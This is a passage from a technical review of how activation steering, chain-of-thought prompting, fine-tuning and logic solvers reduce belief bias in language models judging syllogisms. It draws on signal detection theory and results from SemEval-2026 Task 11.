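| Remove the plausibility term | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 100% | 0 | 4 of 4 |

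The last column gives the AUC, the share of valid–invalid pairs in which the valid argument scores higher. Adding 0.3 to every score raises accuracy by 25 points and halves the content effect (CE), but the believable invalid argument still scores higher than the absurd valid one. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so no constant can raise accuracy above 75% here. Removing the plausibility term corrects the order.

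### When a constant vector can do more

The derivation is exact only if nothing nonlinear happens after the vector is added. All the syllogism studies steer in the middle or later layers, and the activation then passes through more nonlinear layers.

For example, suppose a later layer contains a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The unit receives 2.4 for a plausible conclusion and 0 for an implausible one, and the final score is validity + the unit's output − 1.2. This gives the same four scores as before. If a vector then lowers the unit's input by 2.4 for every argument, the unit outputs zero whether or not the conclusion is plausible, so valid arguments score −0.2 and invalid ones −2.2.

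The ranking is now perfect, but the model rejects every argument. Its accuracy is still 50% and its CE is zero, the same as if it had only become more inclined to reject arguments. Adding a further 1.2 to every score would raise accuracy to 100%. Accuracy and CE can therefore hide a real improvement, and they can also make a threshold shift look like an improvement.

### Sensitivity and response bias

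Psychologists have long debated whether belief affects people's ability to reason or only their willingness to accept a conclusion. Their main tool is signal detection theory, which *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) applies to syllogisms. In this theory, each argument produces a level of "argument strength" in the reasoner's mind, and the reasoner accepts the argument if that strength exceeds a criterion. Researchers usually assume that strengths follow one bell curve for valid arguments and another for invalid ones.

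Sensitivity is how far apart the two curves lie. Response bias is where the reasoner puts the criterion. If both curves have the same spread, sensitivity is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of valid arguments accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of invalid arguments accepted)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A person who accepts 69% of valid and 31% of invalid arguments has a d′ of 1. If the same person becomes more lenient by one standard deviation, the shares rise to 93% and 69%. The gap shrinks from 38 points to 24, which looks like worse reasoning, but d′ is still 1.

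The 1983 experiments at Plymouth raised the same problem. In the first, students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when the conclusion was believable, but when it was unbelievable they accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often. Many theorists took this difference to mean that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged that interpretation in 2010. According to Trippas and colleagues, the three researchers asked people for confidence ratings as well as verdicts, then plotted acceptance of valid arguments against acceptance of invalid ones at each level of confidence. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on a single curve, as they should if believability changes only the threshold for accepting an argument.

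Klauer and Kellen replied that belief bias was more than a response bias, and later experiments gave mixed results. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showed people two syllogisms at once and asked which was valid. This controls for a general tendency to say "valid". They found no belief bias in the first two experiments but found it in later ones, where people could view only one set of premises at a time. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, defended the response-bias account with a model with two decision steps.

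The 2018 meta-analysis of 22 studies and 993 participants models differences between people and between arguments, which pooled data can hide. It found that believability does not generally affect sensitivity, though the effect varies between individuals. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes an example from a 2013 study, in which belief also affected accuracy in people of higher cognitive ability on complex syllogisms with no time limit.

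"Response bias" in this debate means that people use a more lenient criterion for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones. The unsteered model in the table above has this bias. It always scores valid arguments above invalid ones of the same plausibility (2.2 against 0.2 for plausible arguments, −0.2 against −2.2 for implausible ones), but plausibility raises all its scores. A constant vector moves the scores of plausible and implausible arguments by the same amount, so the difference between them remains. Correcting the bias requires a shift that depends on plausibility.

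The actual models probably have more than a response bias. The zero-shot results of Bertolazzi and colleagues imply a d′ of 3.3 for plausible conclusions but only 2.2 for implausible ones in Qwen3-14B. d′ is finite for the six of ten models that scored below 100% on all four combinations of validity and plausibility, and it is higher for plausible conclusions in all six. The Plymouth students showed the opposite pattern, with a d′ of 0 for believable and 1.3 for unbelievable conclusions in the first experiment. The models seem to have particular trouble judging the logic of arguments with implausible conclusions, perhaps because this requires reasoning from false premises. Shifting the threshold separately for plausible and implausible conclusions would not fix this problem.

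### Constant vectors

Valentino and colleagues found that one sign of α favours valid arguments and the other favours invalid ones, as a threshold shift would. Two of their published results are also about the size expected from such a shift.

A threshold shift in a model with no belief bias would look almost the same as the improvement reported for Qwen2.5 7B. Suppose a model accepts 94% of valid arguments and rejects 84% of invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion is plausible. Valentino's formula still gives it a content effect of 5 points. If the scores for valid and invalid arguments follow bell curves of equal spread, moving the threshold until the two accuracies are equal brings both to 89.9%. Overall accuracy then rises from 89.0% to 89.9%, and the content effect falls from 5 to 0. For Qwen2.5 7B, the reported accuracy rose from 88.85% to 89.90%, and the content effect fell from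 5.39 to 0.96.

The 15-point gain of Llama 3.2 1B could have the same cause. Its unsteered scores are close to those of a model that nearly always gives one answer. If it accepted only 18% of valid arguments and 2% of invalid ones, its accuracy would be 58% and its d′ about 1.1. Moving the threshold to its best position would then raise accuracy to about 72%, compared with the reported 73.56%. These acceptance rates are guesses that match the published unsteered accuracy, so the calculation shows only that a threshold shift could produce a gain of about this size. A shift could also explain why some models did not respond to steering, since their thresholds may already have been near the best position.

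The results of Bertolazzi and colleagues are harder to explain as a threshold shift. For their two main models, one can estimate the effect of a pure threshold shift by assuming that the scores in each of the four groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. Each group's accuracy without steering then determines how far its average score lies from the threshold. The table also shows the estimated effect of removing the influence of plausibility, calculated by giving plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity the same average score.

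| | Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-32B, CE | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 81.6 | 0.35 | 86.5 | 0.21 |
| Best threshold shift (estimate) | 82 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.18 |
| Plausibility removed (estimate) | 91 | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| Reported with the vector | 82.2 | 0.07 | 96.7 | 0.04 |

(Qwen2.5-32B made no mistakes on valid plausible arguments, which would put that group infinitely far from the threshold. The estimates count half a mistake instead, a common correction.)

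For Qwen2.5-32B, a threshold shift could reduce CE to 0.07 only by making the model give nearly the same answer to everything, which would lower accuracy to about 54%. Accuracy stayed at 82%, so the vector must have done something other than shift the threshold. If it had removed only the influence of plausibility, accuracy should have risen to about 91%, so it probably also weakened the model's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

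Qwen3-14B exceeds both estimates. Its steered accuracy still needs confirmation, but if it is correct, the result would mean that the vector improved the model's sensitivity to logic as well as reducing its bias.

The estimate for Qwen3-14B also depends heavily on the bell curves. The unsteered model mostly erred by rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions. If all the valid arguments it rejected lay just below the threshold, with no invalid ones nearby, a small shift towards "valid" would correct all of those mistakes. Accuracy would then be 97.0% and CE 0.03, slightly better than the reported results. A well-placed threshold could therefore explain those results if the model already ranked nearly all the arguments correctly.

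We can't tell from the published figures how well the unsteered Qwen3-14B ranked valid arguments above invalid ones. A model must have ranked a pair correctly if it accepted the valid argument and rejected the invalid one, and wrongly if it made both mistakes. Other pairs could be in either order. With the four groups weighted equally, the unsteered model accepted 79% of valid arguments and rejected 94% of invalid ones, so its AUC, the share of pairs ranked correctly, could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.99. The steered model's AUC must be at least 0.93, so the two ranges overlap.

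Researchers could measure AUC directly by ranking arguments by the difference between the model's scores for "valid" and "invalid". With people, they have to rely on confidence ratings. As a simple control, they could add a constant to the model's score for "valid", choose the best constant on separate arguments, and compare the result with steering. Yuan and Vlachos ran such a control in their study of contradictions. If a steering vector did no better than the constant on syllogisms, it would be a needlessly complicated way to shift the answer threshold.

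Another test could use the steering strengths that Valentino and colleagues tried, from −3 to 3. Each strength α gives one acceptance rate for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. Plotting these points on the same axes as those from the simple constant would show whether steering leaves the model's original curve. Points above that curve would mean that the steered model accepts more valid arguments while accepting the same share of invalid ones.

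### Vectors chosen by a classifier

K-CAST and the adapted CAST add or subtract a vector depending on whether a classifier predicts that the argument is valid. If the later layers were linear, the new score would be

s′ = s + kŷ

where ŷ is the predicted class, +1 or −1 as before, and k is the size of the push. This can change the ranking. In the example with scores of 2.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −2.2, a push of 0.3 in the correct direction gives 2.5, 0.1, −0.1 and −2.5. Every verdict is now right and every pair is in the right order.

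The improvement comes entirely from the classifier's prediction, ŷ, however. Arguments with the same prediction are steered in the same way, so their order cannot change. A higher AUC would therefore show that these methods do more than move one threshold, but it would not answer the objection that the classifier determines the answer. To address that objection, researchers would need to calculate AUC separately for arguments predicted valid and those predicted invalid. The classifier's prediction is constant within each group, so any improvement would have to come from the model's response to steering.

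By this standard, K-CAST did better than a single constant on Llama 3.2 3B. The results for Qwen2.5 3B are inconclusive, because accuracy hardly changed and a small fall in Valentino's content effect can come from balancing accuracy on valid and invalid arguments. Neither result shows that the model got better at ranking arguments with the same vote.

The centroid method is a more extreme case. It gives every argument in a predicted class the same last-token activation. If the later layers used only that activation, the model would produce just two scores and could not rank arguments within a predicted class. If ties count as half right, its AUC would equal the average of the probe's accuracy on valid arguments and its accuracy on invalid ones. A probe that is right 97% of the time on both would give the steered model an AUC of 0.97, even if the model had lost all other information about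 the argument. The later layers can still use information from the earlier tokens, so the actual scores may vary more.

### Learned targets

The Abstractors compute a different target for each argument, so the steering differs between arguments even without a separate classifier. Maraia and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B are extreme enough to rule out a threshold shift without any assumption about bell curves.

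Before steering, this model had a bias-penalised accuracy of 30.2, so it must have judged at most about 42% of the conflict items correctly. These items are valid arguments with implausible conclusions and invalid arguments with plausible ones. If every valid argument is paired with every invalid one, a pair is in the wrong order when the model rejects the valid argument and accepts the invalid one. If the model rejects a share r of the valid arguments and accepts a share a of the invalid ones, r × a of the pairs are in the wrong order. An accuracy of 42% means that r + a is about 1.15, and since neither share can exceed 1, r × a is at least 0.15, or 15% of the pairs.

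After steering, the model scored 96.1, which means it judged at least 96% of the conflict items correctly. No more than about 8% of these pairs can therefore be in the wrong order. The order of the arguments must have changed, and a threshold shift could not have changed it. The same calculation is inconclusive for the other five models because they had judged more than half of the conflict items correctly before steering. They probably improved in the same way, since they gained a lot on conflict items and lost little on the rest.

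A better ranking still does not show that the model reasons better, since the Abstractor may have supplied its own estimate of validity.

### Projection

Projection acts on plausibility directly. Removing a share λ of the component along the plausibility direction p changes the score to

s′ = s − λ(h · p)(w · p)

The term h · p is the amount of plausibility in the activation. Removing part of it reduces both the advantage of believable conclusions and the disadvantage of unbelievable ones, which is the correction needed if the response-bias account is right. In the example, removing a fifth of the plausibility term reduces its weight from 1.2 to 0.96. The scores become 1.96, 0.04, −0.04 and −1.96, and the model gets all four answers right.

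Cleaning a steering vector is different because researchers still add the same cleaned vector to every activation. In the linear case, this is still a threshold shift, even if that vector has little to do with plausibility.

Removing plausibility from the activations would also avoid the classifier objection, because the method never predicts whether an argument is valid. A large rise in AUC over all the arguments would be good evidence that believability had been obscuring the model's own judgement of the logic. Researchers would also have to check AUC separately for plausible and implausible arguments. The directions for validity and plausibility overlap, so the projection could lower AUC within each group while raising it overall, leaving the model less biased but worse at logic.

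## Steering compared with written reasoning, fine-tuning and solvers

Researchers can also reduce the content effect without editing activations, by asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), training it further on syllogisms, or having it translate each argument for a program that checks the logic. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared chain of thought with their debiasing vector on the same test, and chain of thought was more accurate in both main models.

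### Written reasoning and the debiasing vector

When told to think step by step, nine of the ten models judged about 90% or more of the arguments correctly, and Gemma3-4B judged 89.3% correctly. The content effect (CE) ranged from −0.006 to 0.147, compared with 0.063 to 0.418 when the models answered immediately. The table compares the methods in the two main models, and its bias-penalised accuracy is calculated from the other two columns.

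| Model and method | Accuracy | CE | Bias-penalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, answering at once | 81.6 | 0.348 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, debiasing vector | 82.2 | 0.072 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | 94.6 | 0.095 | 86 |
| Qwen3-14B, answering at once | 86.5 | 0.213 | 68 |
| Qwen3-14B, debiasing vector | 96.7 | 0.043 | 93 |
| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning | 98.5 | 0.017 | 97 |

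In Qwen2.5-32B, the vector lowered CE slightly more, but written reasoning gave 12 more correct answers per 100 arguments. In Qwen3-14B, written reasoning lowered CE more and was more accurate, even if we accept the doubtful steered accuracy of 96.7%. The comparison slightly favours the vector because the researchers chose its layer based on the results.

Written reasoning did not reduce the bias in every model. In Qwen3-32B, it raised accuracy from 90.9% to 95.6% but left CE at 0.064. Most of the remaining mistakes were on valid arguments with implausible conclusions, where accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.4%.

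The method also works only if the model reasons in writing. Qwen2.5-7B reached 89.7% with one wording of the instruction but mostly answered immediately with the other two. Its average over the three wordings was 75.5%, about the same as without the instruction.

### A less favourable result

Maraia and colleagues found written reasoning much less useful than steering with their Abstractors. In English, written reasoning averaged 72.0 in bias-penalised accuracy across six models, compared with 97.0 for steering and 58.1 for the unmodified models.

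Three of these models also appear in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues. The belief gap in bias-penalised accuracy equals |CE|, so we can convert their results to bias-penalised accuracy by multiplying accuracy by 1 − |CE|. For Qwen2.5-7B with written reasoning, this gives 89.66 × (1 − 0.147), or about 76.

| Model and prompt | Bertolazzi and colleagues (converted) | Maraia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
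| Qwen2.5-7B, answering at once | 44 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written reasoning | 76 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B, answering at once | 68 | 72 |
| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning | 97 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B, answering at once | 76 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 12B, written reasoning | 94 | 87 |

In both studies, written reasoning adds just over 30 points in Qwen2.5-7B. But in Qwen3-14B it adds 29 points in one study and 11 in the other, and in Gemma 3 12B it adds 19 and 7, respectively.

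The most likely cause is how long the models could reason. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models to reason at length before they answer, but Maraia and colleagues asked all their models to conclude "within a few sentences" and stopped them after 512 tokens. Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 models to keep their thinking concise, but they report no token limit. They also used the sampling settings recommended for Qwen3, whereas Maraia and colleagues always took the most probable next token.

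A model that reaches the token limit may never state a verdict. Maraia and colleagues searched each response for "valid" or "invalid" after phrases such as "final answer" and, if that failed, in the last 200 characters. They don't report how many responses contained no verdict, how they scored those, or whether Qwen3's thinking mode was on. If they counted missing verdicts as mistakes, losing about 14% of verdicts evenly across the four groups would be enough to lower Qwen3-14B's score from 97 to 83. The low score would then reflect the token limit and be weak evidence of bias.

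This explanation is less convincing for Gemma 3 12B, which is not trained for long reasoning and which both teams ran without random sampling. The studies also used different arguments. Rerunning the models with a limit of several thousand tokens would show how much of the gap comes from truncation.

Truncation cannot explain every error, because Maraia and colleagues print a complete response that reasons badly. The argument was that all cows are mammals, some mammals are not birds, so no birds are cows. The premises leave open whether some cows are birds, so the argument is invalid. Although the prompt had told the model to ignore plausibility, it called the argument valid and explained that a bird is not a mammal, which is true but not among the premises. Writing out the reasoning let the model add a fact from its own knowledge and then reason correctly from that fact.

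### Fine-tuning

Maraia and colleagues fine-tuned models with PiSSA, a method that changes only a small part of the weights. It splits a weight matrix W into two pieces:

W = AB + R

Here, the product AB contains the 16 strongest components of W, and R contains the rest. Training changes the narrow matrices A and B and keeps R fixed. The researchers applied this to the matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. They trained on the English arguments and on the same arguments written with letters, with the correct verdict as the target.

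According to the paper's text, the researchers tested fine-tuning and written reasoning on three models and only one of the three cross-validation folds, but the main table gives English results for all six models. The paper lists training settings only for those three models and does not explain where the other results come from.

An appendix compares the methods more fairly by testing them all on the same fold for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-7B. The table shows bias-penalised accuracy averaged across the three models.

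| Languages | Steering | Fine-tuning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0 | 95.1 | 61.9 |
| Six high-resource languages | 84.3 | 85.4 | 50.2 |
| Three low-resource languages | 66.1 | 66.9 | 52.9 |

Steering and fine-tuning are about equally good. In English, steering leads only because of Mistral-7B, where it scored 94.8 against 88.1. Fine-tuning did better on the other two models. In the other languages, fine-tuning is about a point ahead when both methods are averaged over the same three models. The paper's main table shows steering slightly ahead because it compares an average over six models with an average over three.

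The researchers prefer steering because it leaves the weights unchanged and users can switch it off. Developers can also store a low-rank fine-tuning update separately and leave it out, which makes this advantage smaller. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may damage other abilities, but they did not test fine-tuned models on the exam questions, and the accuracy of steered models on those questions fell.

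Steering is the larger intervention in this case by parameter count. Based on the published dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning trained about 10 million parameters, while the five Abstractors for that model have about 43 million. Both the fine-tuned models and the Abstractors had seen the test's logical forms in training.

### A shared competition

In January 2026, SemEval opened the evaluation phase of Task 11, its competition on content effects in syllogisms. The organisers included Valentino, first author of the contrastive steering study. They set four subtasks:

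1. Judge whether English syllogisms are valid.
2. Do the same when the text contains irrelevant premises, and identify the relevant ones.
3. Judge validity in 12 languages.
4. Judge validity and identify the relevant premises in 12 languages.

The organisers provided labelled training data only in English. They named steering as one of the existing remedies, but none of the competition systems described below used it, so those systems' results allow only an indirect comparison with steering.

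The English test for the first subtask contained 191 syllogisms, and at least nine teams got every one right. Among the other teams, the ranking depended heavily on how evenly a team's mistakes were spread across the groups, because the formula strongly rewards equal accuracy. Two teams with one mistake each scored 57.68, since a single mistake makes one group less accurate than the others and raises the content effect to about 1. Another team made four mistakes, apparently one in each group, and scored 95.81.

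*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, by a team from Charles University in Prague, gives a formula for the content effect that an unbiased model shows by chance. If the model judges each argument correctly with probability a, and each group has N arguments, then

expected content effect ≈ 200 √( a(1 − a) / (πN) )

An unbiased model that is 98% accurate, with 48 arguments per group, would show a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance, which would reduce its final score to about 45. The researchers simulated many such models and found that only four submissions to the first subtask had a content effect too large to be explained by chance.

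We can use the same formula to estimate how a steered model might have ranked. The Abstractor models were about 97% accurate in English on their own test. An unbiased model with that accuracy should score about 42 in the competition, close to the 39.08 that placed the Charles University team 19th of 35. This is only a rough estimate, because the two tests contain different arguments.

### Translating arguments into logic

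Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a language model only to rewrite the argument and left the verdict to an ordinary program. Google's Gemini 3 Flash replaces the nouns with letters and puts each statement into a standard form. The program then works in three steps:

1. Classify each statement as "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". The three types in order are the argument's mood.
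2. Find the middle term and note whether it is the subject or the predicate of each premise. This gives the argument's figure, of which there are four.
3. Look up the mood and figure in a table of the 24 valid combinations, out of 256 possible ones.

The earlier argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers, becomes "all A are B, all C are B, so all C are A". The middle term, B, is the predicate of both premises, which makes this the second figure. The table has no valid entry for three "all" statements in that figure, so the program returns "invalid". The program has no information about roses that could influence this result.

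For languages other than English, the model first translates the logical words into English. The system got every answer right in the first and third subtasks with this step, but accuracy in the multilingual test fell to 96.88% when it was removed. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score on the first subtask by looking up the 24 valid forms in a table.

The Charles University team instead used a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of the conclusion. A small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters translates each sentence into a formula. "All roses are flowers" becomes

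∀x (rose(x) → flower(x))

which means that anything that is a rose is also a flower. The model translates one sentence at a time, so that it does not see the whole argument and judge its plausibility. This precaution made little difference, since translating the whole argument at once gave almost the same accuracy (95.81% against 95.83% on validation data).

The notation mattered far more. The team had the model write LaTeX, a common format for mathematical text, and automatically converted it to the prover's notation. When the model wrote the prover's notation directly, 18% of its formulas had syntax errors and accuracy fell to 85.97%. Muhamad and colleagues similarly got better results from plain sentences with letters (98.95%) than from logical formulas (96.85%).

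The prover was essential. When the Charles University team instead gave the finished formulas back to the same model and asked for the verdict, accuracy was only 79.22% and the content effect was 20.21 points. The formulas still contained words such as "rose" and "flower", so what the model had learned about them could still influence its verdict.

A third design keeps the language models' own verdicts. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, combined five classifiers built from three open-weight models and used the logic solver Z3 to break ties.

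The table compares the best score in each subtask with the final scores of Muhamad and colleagues' lookup system and the Charles University theorem prover.

| Subtask | Best score | Lookup system | Theorem prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| English validity | 100 | 100 | 39.08 |
| English, irrelevant premises | 100 | 46.31 | 39.49 |
| Multilingual validity | 100 | 100 | 31.45 |
| Multilingual, irrelevant premises | 97.18 | 43.83 | 45.20 |

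In their tables, Muhamad and colleagues' system ranks sixth in the second subtask, although they claim in their conclusion that it placed in the top five in every subtask. In the first subtask, it is listed ninth but shares the top score. In the fourth, the theorem prover was less accurate than their system (84.9% against 91.15%) but ranked higher because its content effect was lower.

A perfect score was possible without a solver. Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned a network on synthetic arguments and came first in the second and third subtasks.

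The main weakness of the translation methods is ambiguous language. One argument in the competition data starts with "It is not true that any flower is a plant", followed by the premise that all roses are flowers. If the first sentence means that no flower is a plant, it follows that some roses are not plants, but if it means only that some flowers are not plants, nothing follows about whether roses are plants. The Charles University system used the second reading, while the organisers intended the first, and even a perfect theorem prover cannot correct that mismatch. Of the system's 21 validation errors, the team attributes nine to such differences in interpretation, ten to wrong labels in the data and only two to clear mistakes by its method.

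### Do current models still show the bias?

The competition papers also tested language models without a solver. In the main experiments by Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash judged the arguments directly. The last column gives the content effect that an unbiased model with the same accuracy would show by chance, calculated with the formula above.

| Test | Accuracy | Content effect | Expected by chance |
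|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.43 | 2.13 | 2.0 |
| English, irrelevant premises | 95.78 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Multilingual | 96.87 | 4.16 | 2.8 |
| Multilingual, irrelevant premises | 86.98 | 7.29 | 5.5 |

In plain English syllogisms, the model showed no more content effect than chance would produce. The other figures are somewhat higher than expected, but SemEval's measure also counts a general preference for "valid" or "invalid", so plausibility may not be the cause of the excess.

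Even the few mistakes are doubtful evidence of bias. Muhamad and colleagues give this example of the model trusting a believable conclusion: no bikes are cars, every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. The official label is "invalid", but the competition assumes that every term applies to at least one thing, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The Charles University team found a similar argument in the data and classed it as logically valid but not a proper syllogism, because it lacks the required structure.

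The Spanish example from Muhamad and colleagues is no clearer. They translate its premises as "It is not the case that every key is an object" and "Everything that is a wrench is a tool", and its conclusion is that some tools are not objects. They count the model's rejection of this argument as a mistake, but in their translation the conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is about keys and the second is about wrenches.

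In an initial trial by the same team on unmodified English arguments, accuracy was only 92.10% and the content effect was 10.63, more than twice what would be expected by chance on a test of about the same size. The paper does not explain why this result is so much worse than the later one. The prompt may have been different, and if so, the bias could return when the wording changes.

Small reasoning models can still be clearly biased. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Qwen3 4B Thinking, which is trained to reason at length, judged 84.17% of the 500 validation arguments correctly. Its content effect was 14.67 points, about four times the 3.7 expected by chance. The ten wrong labels the team identified are too few to explain an effect this large.

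Yet the Qwen3-4B model that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested had a content effect of only about 2 points by SemEval's formula when it reasoned in writing. The two models are different versions. Bertolazzi and colleagues also used arguments with uniform sentences such as "All labradors are dogs", while the competition used varied ones such as "The entire set of people is composed of living organisms". Testing one model on both sets of arguments would show whether varied wording brings the bias back.

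### Access and cost

The methods also differ in what they require from the user and the model.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Work for each argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering vector | Activations | Average activations and choose a layer | One addition at one layer |
| Abstractors | Activations | Train a network for each steered layer | Two passes over the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Train on labelled arguments | Nothing extra |
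| Written reasoning | Text only | Write a prompt | Often hundreds of extra tokens |
| Translation and solver | Text only | Write prompts and conversion rules | One or more model calls and a quick logic check |

For a prompt of 100 tokens, Abstractors make the model process 200 tokens in total. Written reasoning with a limit of 512 tokens could bring the total to more than 600, and the model must generate the extra tokens one at a time. Adding a constant vector takes almost no extra computation. Steering is therefore attractive when a model must judge many arguments quickly, although a fine-tuned model is equally fast.

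Maraia and colleagues acknowledge that customers cannot steer a commercial model that provides only text. These customers could still use written reasoning or a solver, as Muhamad and colleagues did with Gemini.

For syllogisms, a solver also lets users check the translation and know exactly which rule produced the verdict, while a steered model gives only the verdict. But the lookup table covers only syllogisms, and a theorem prover can assess only arguments that someone can state precisely in its logic. Neither could judge whether wet streets and umbrellas are good evidence of rain, which written reasoning can at least address.
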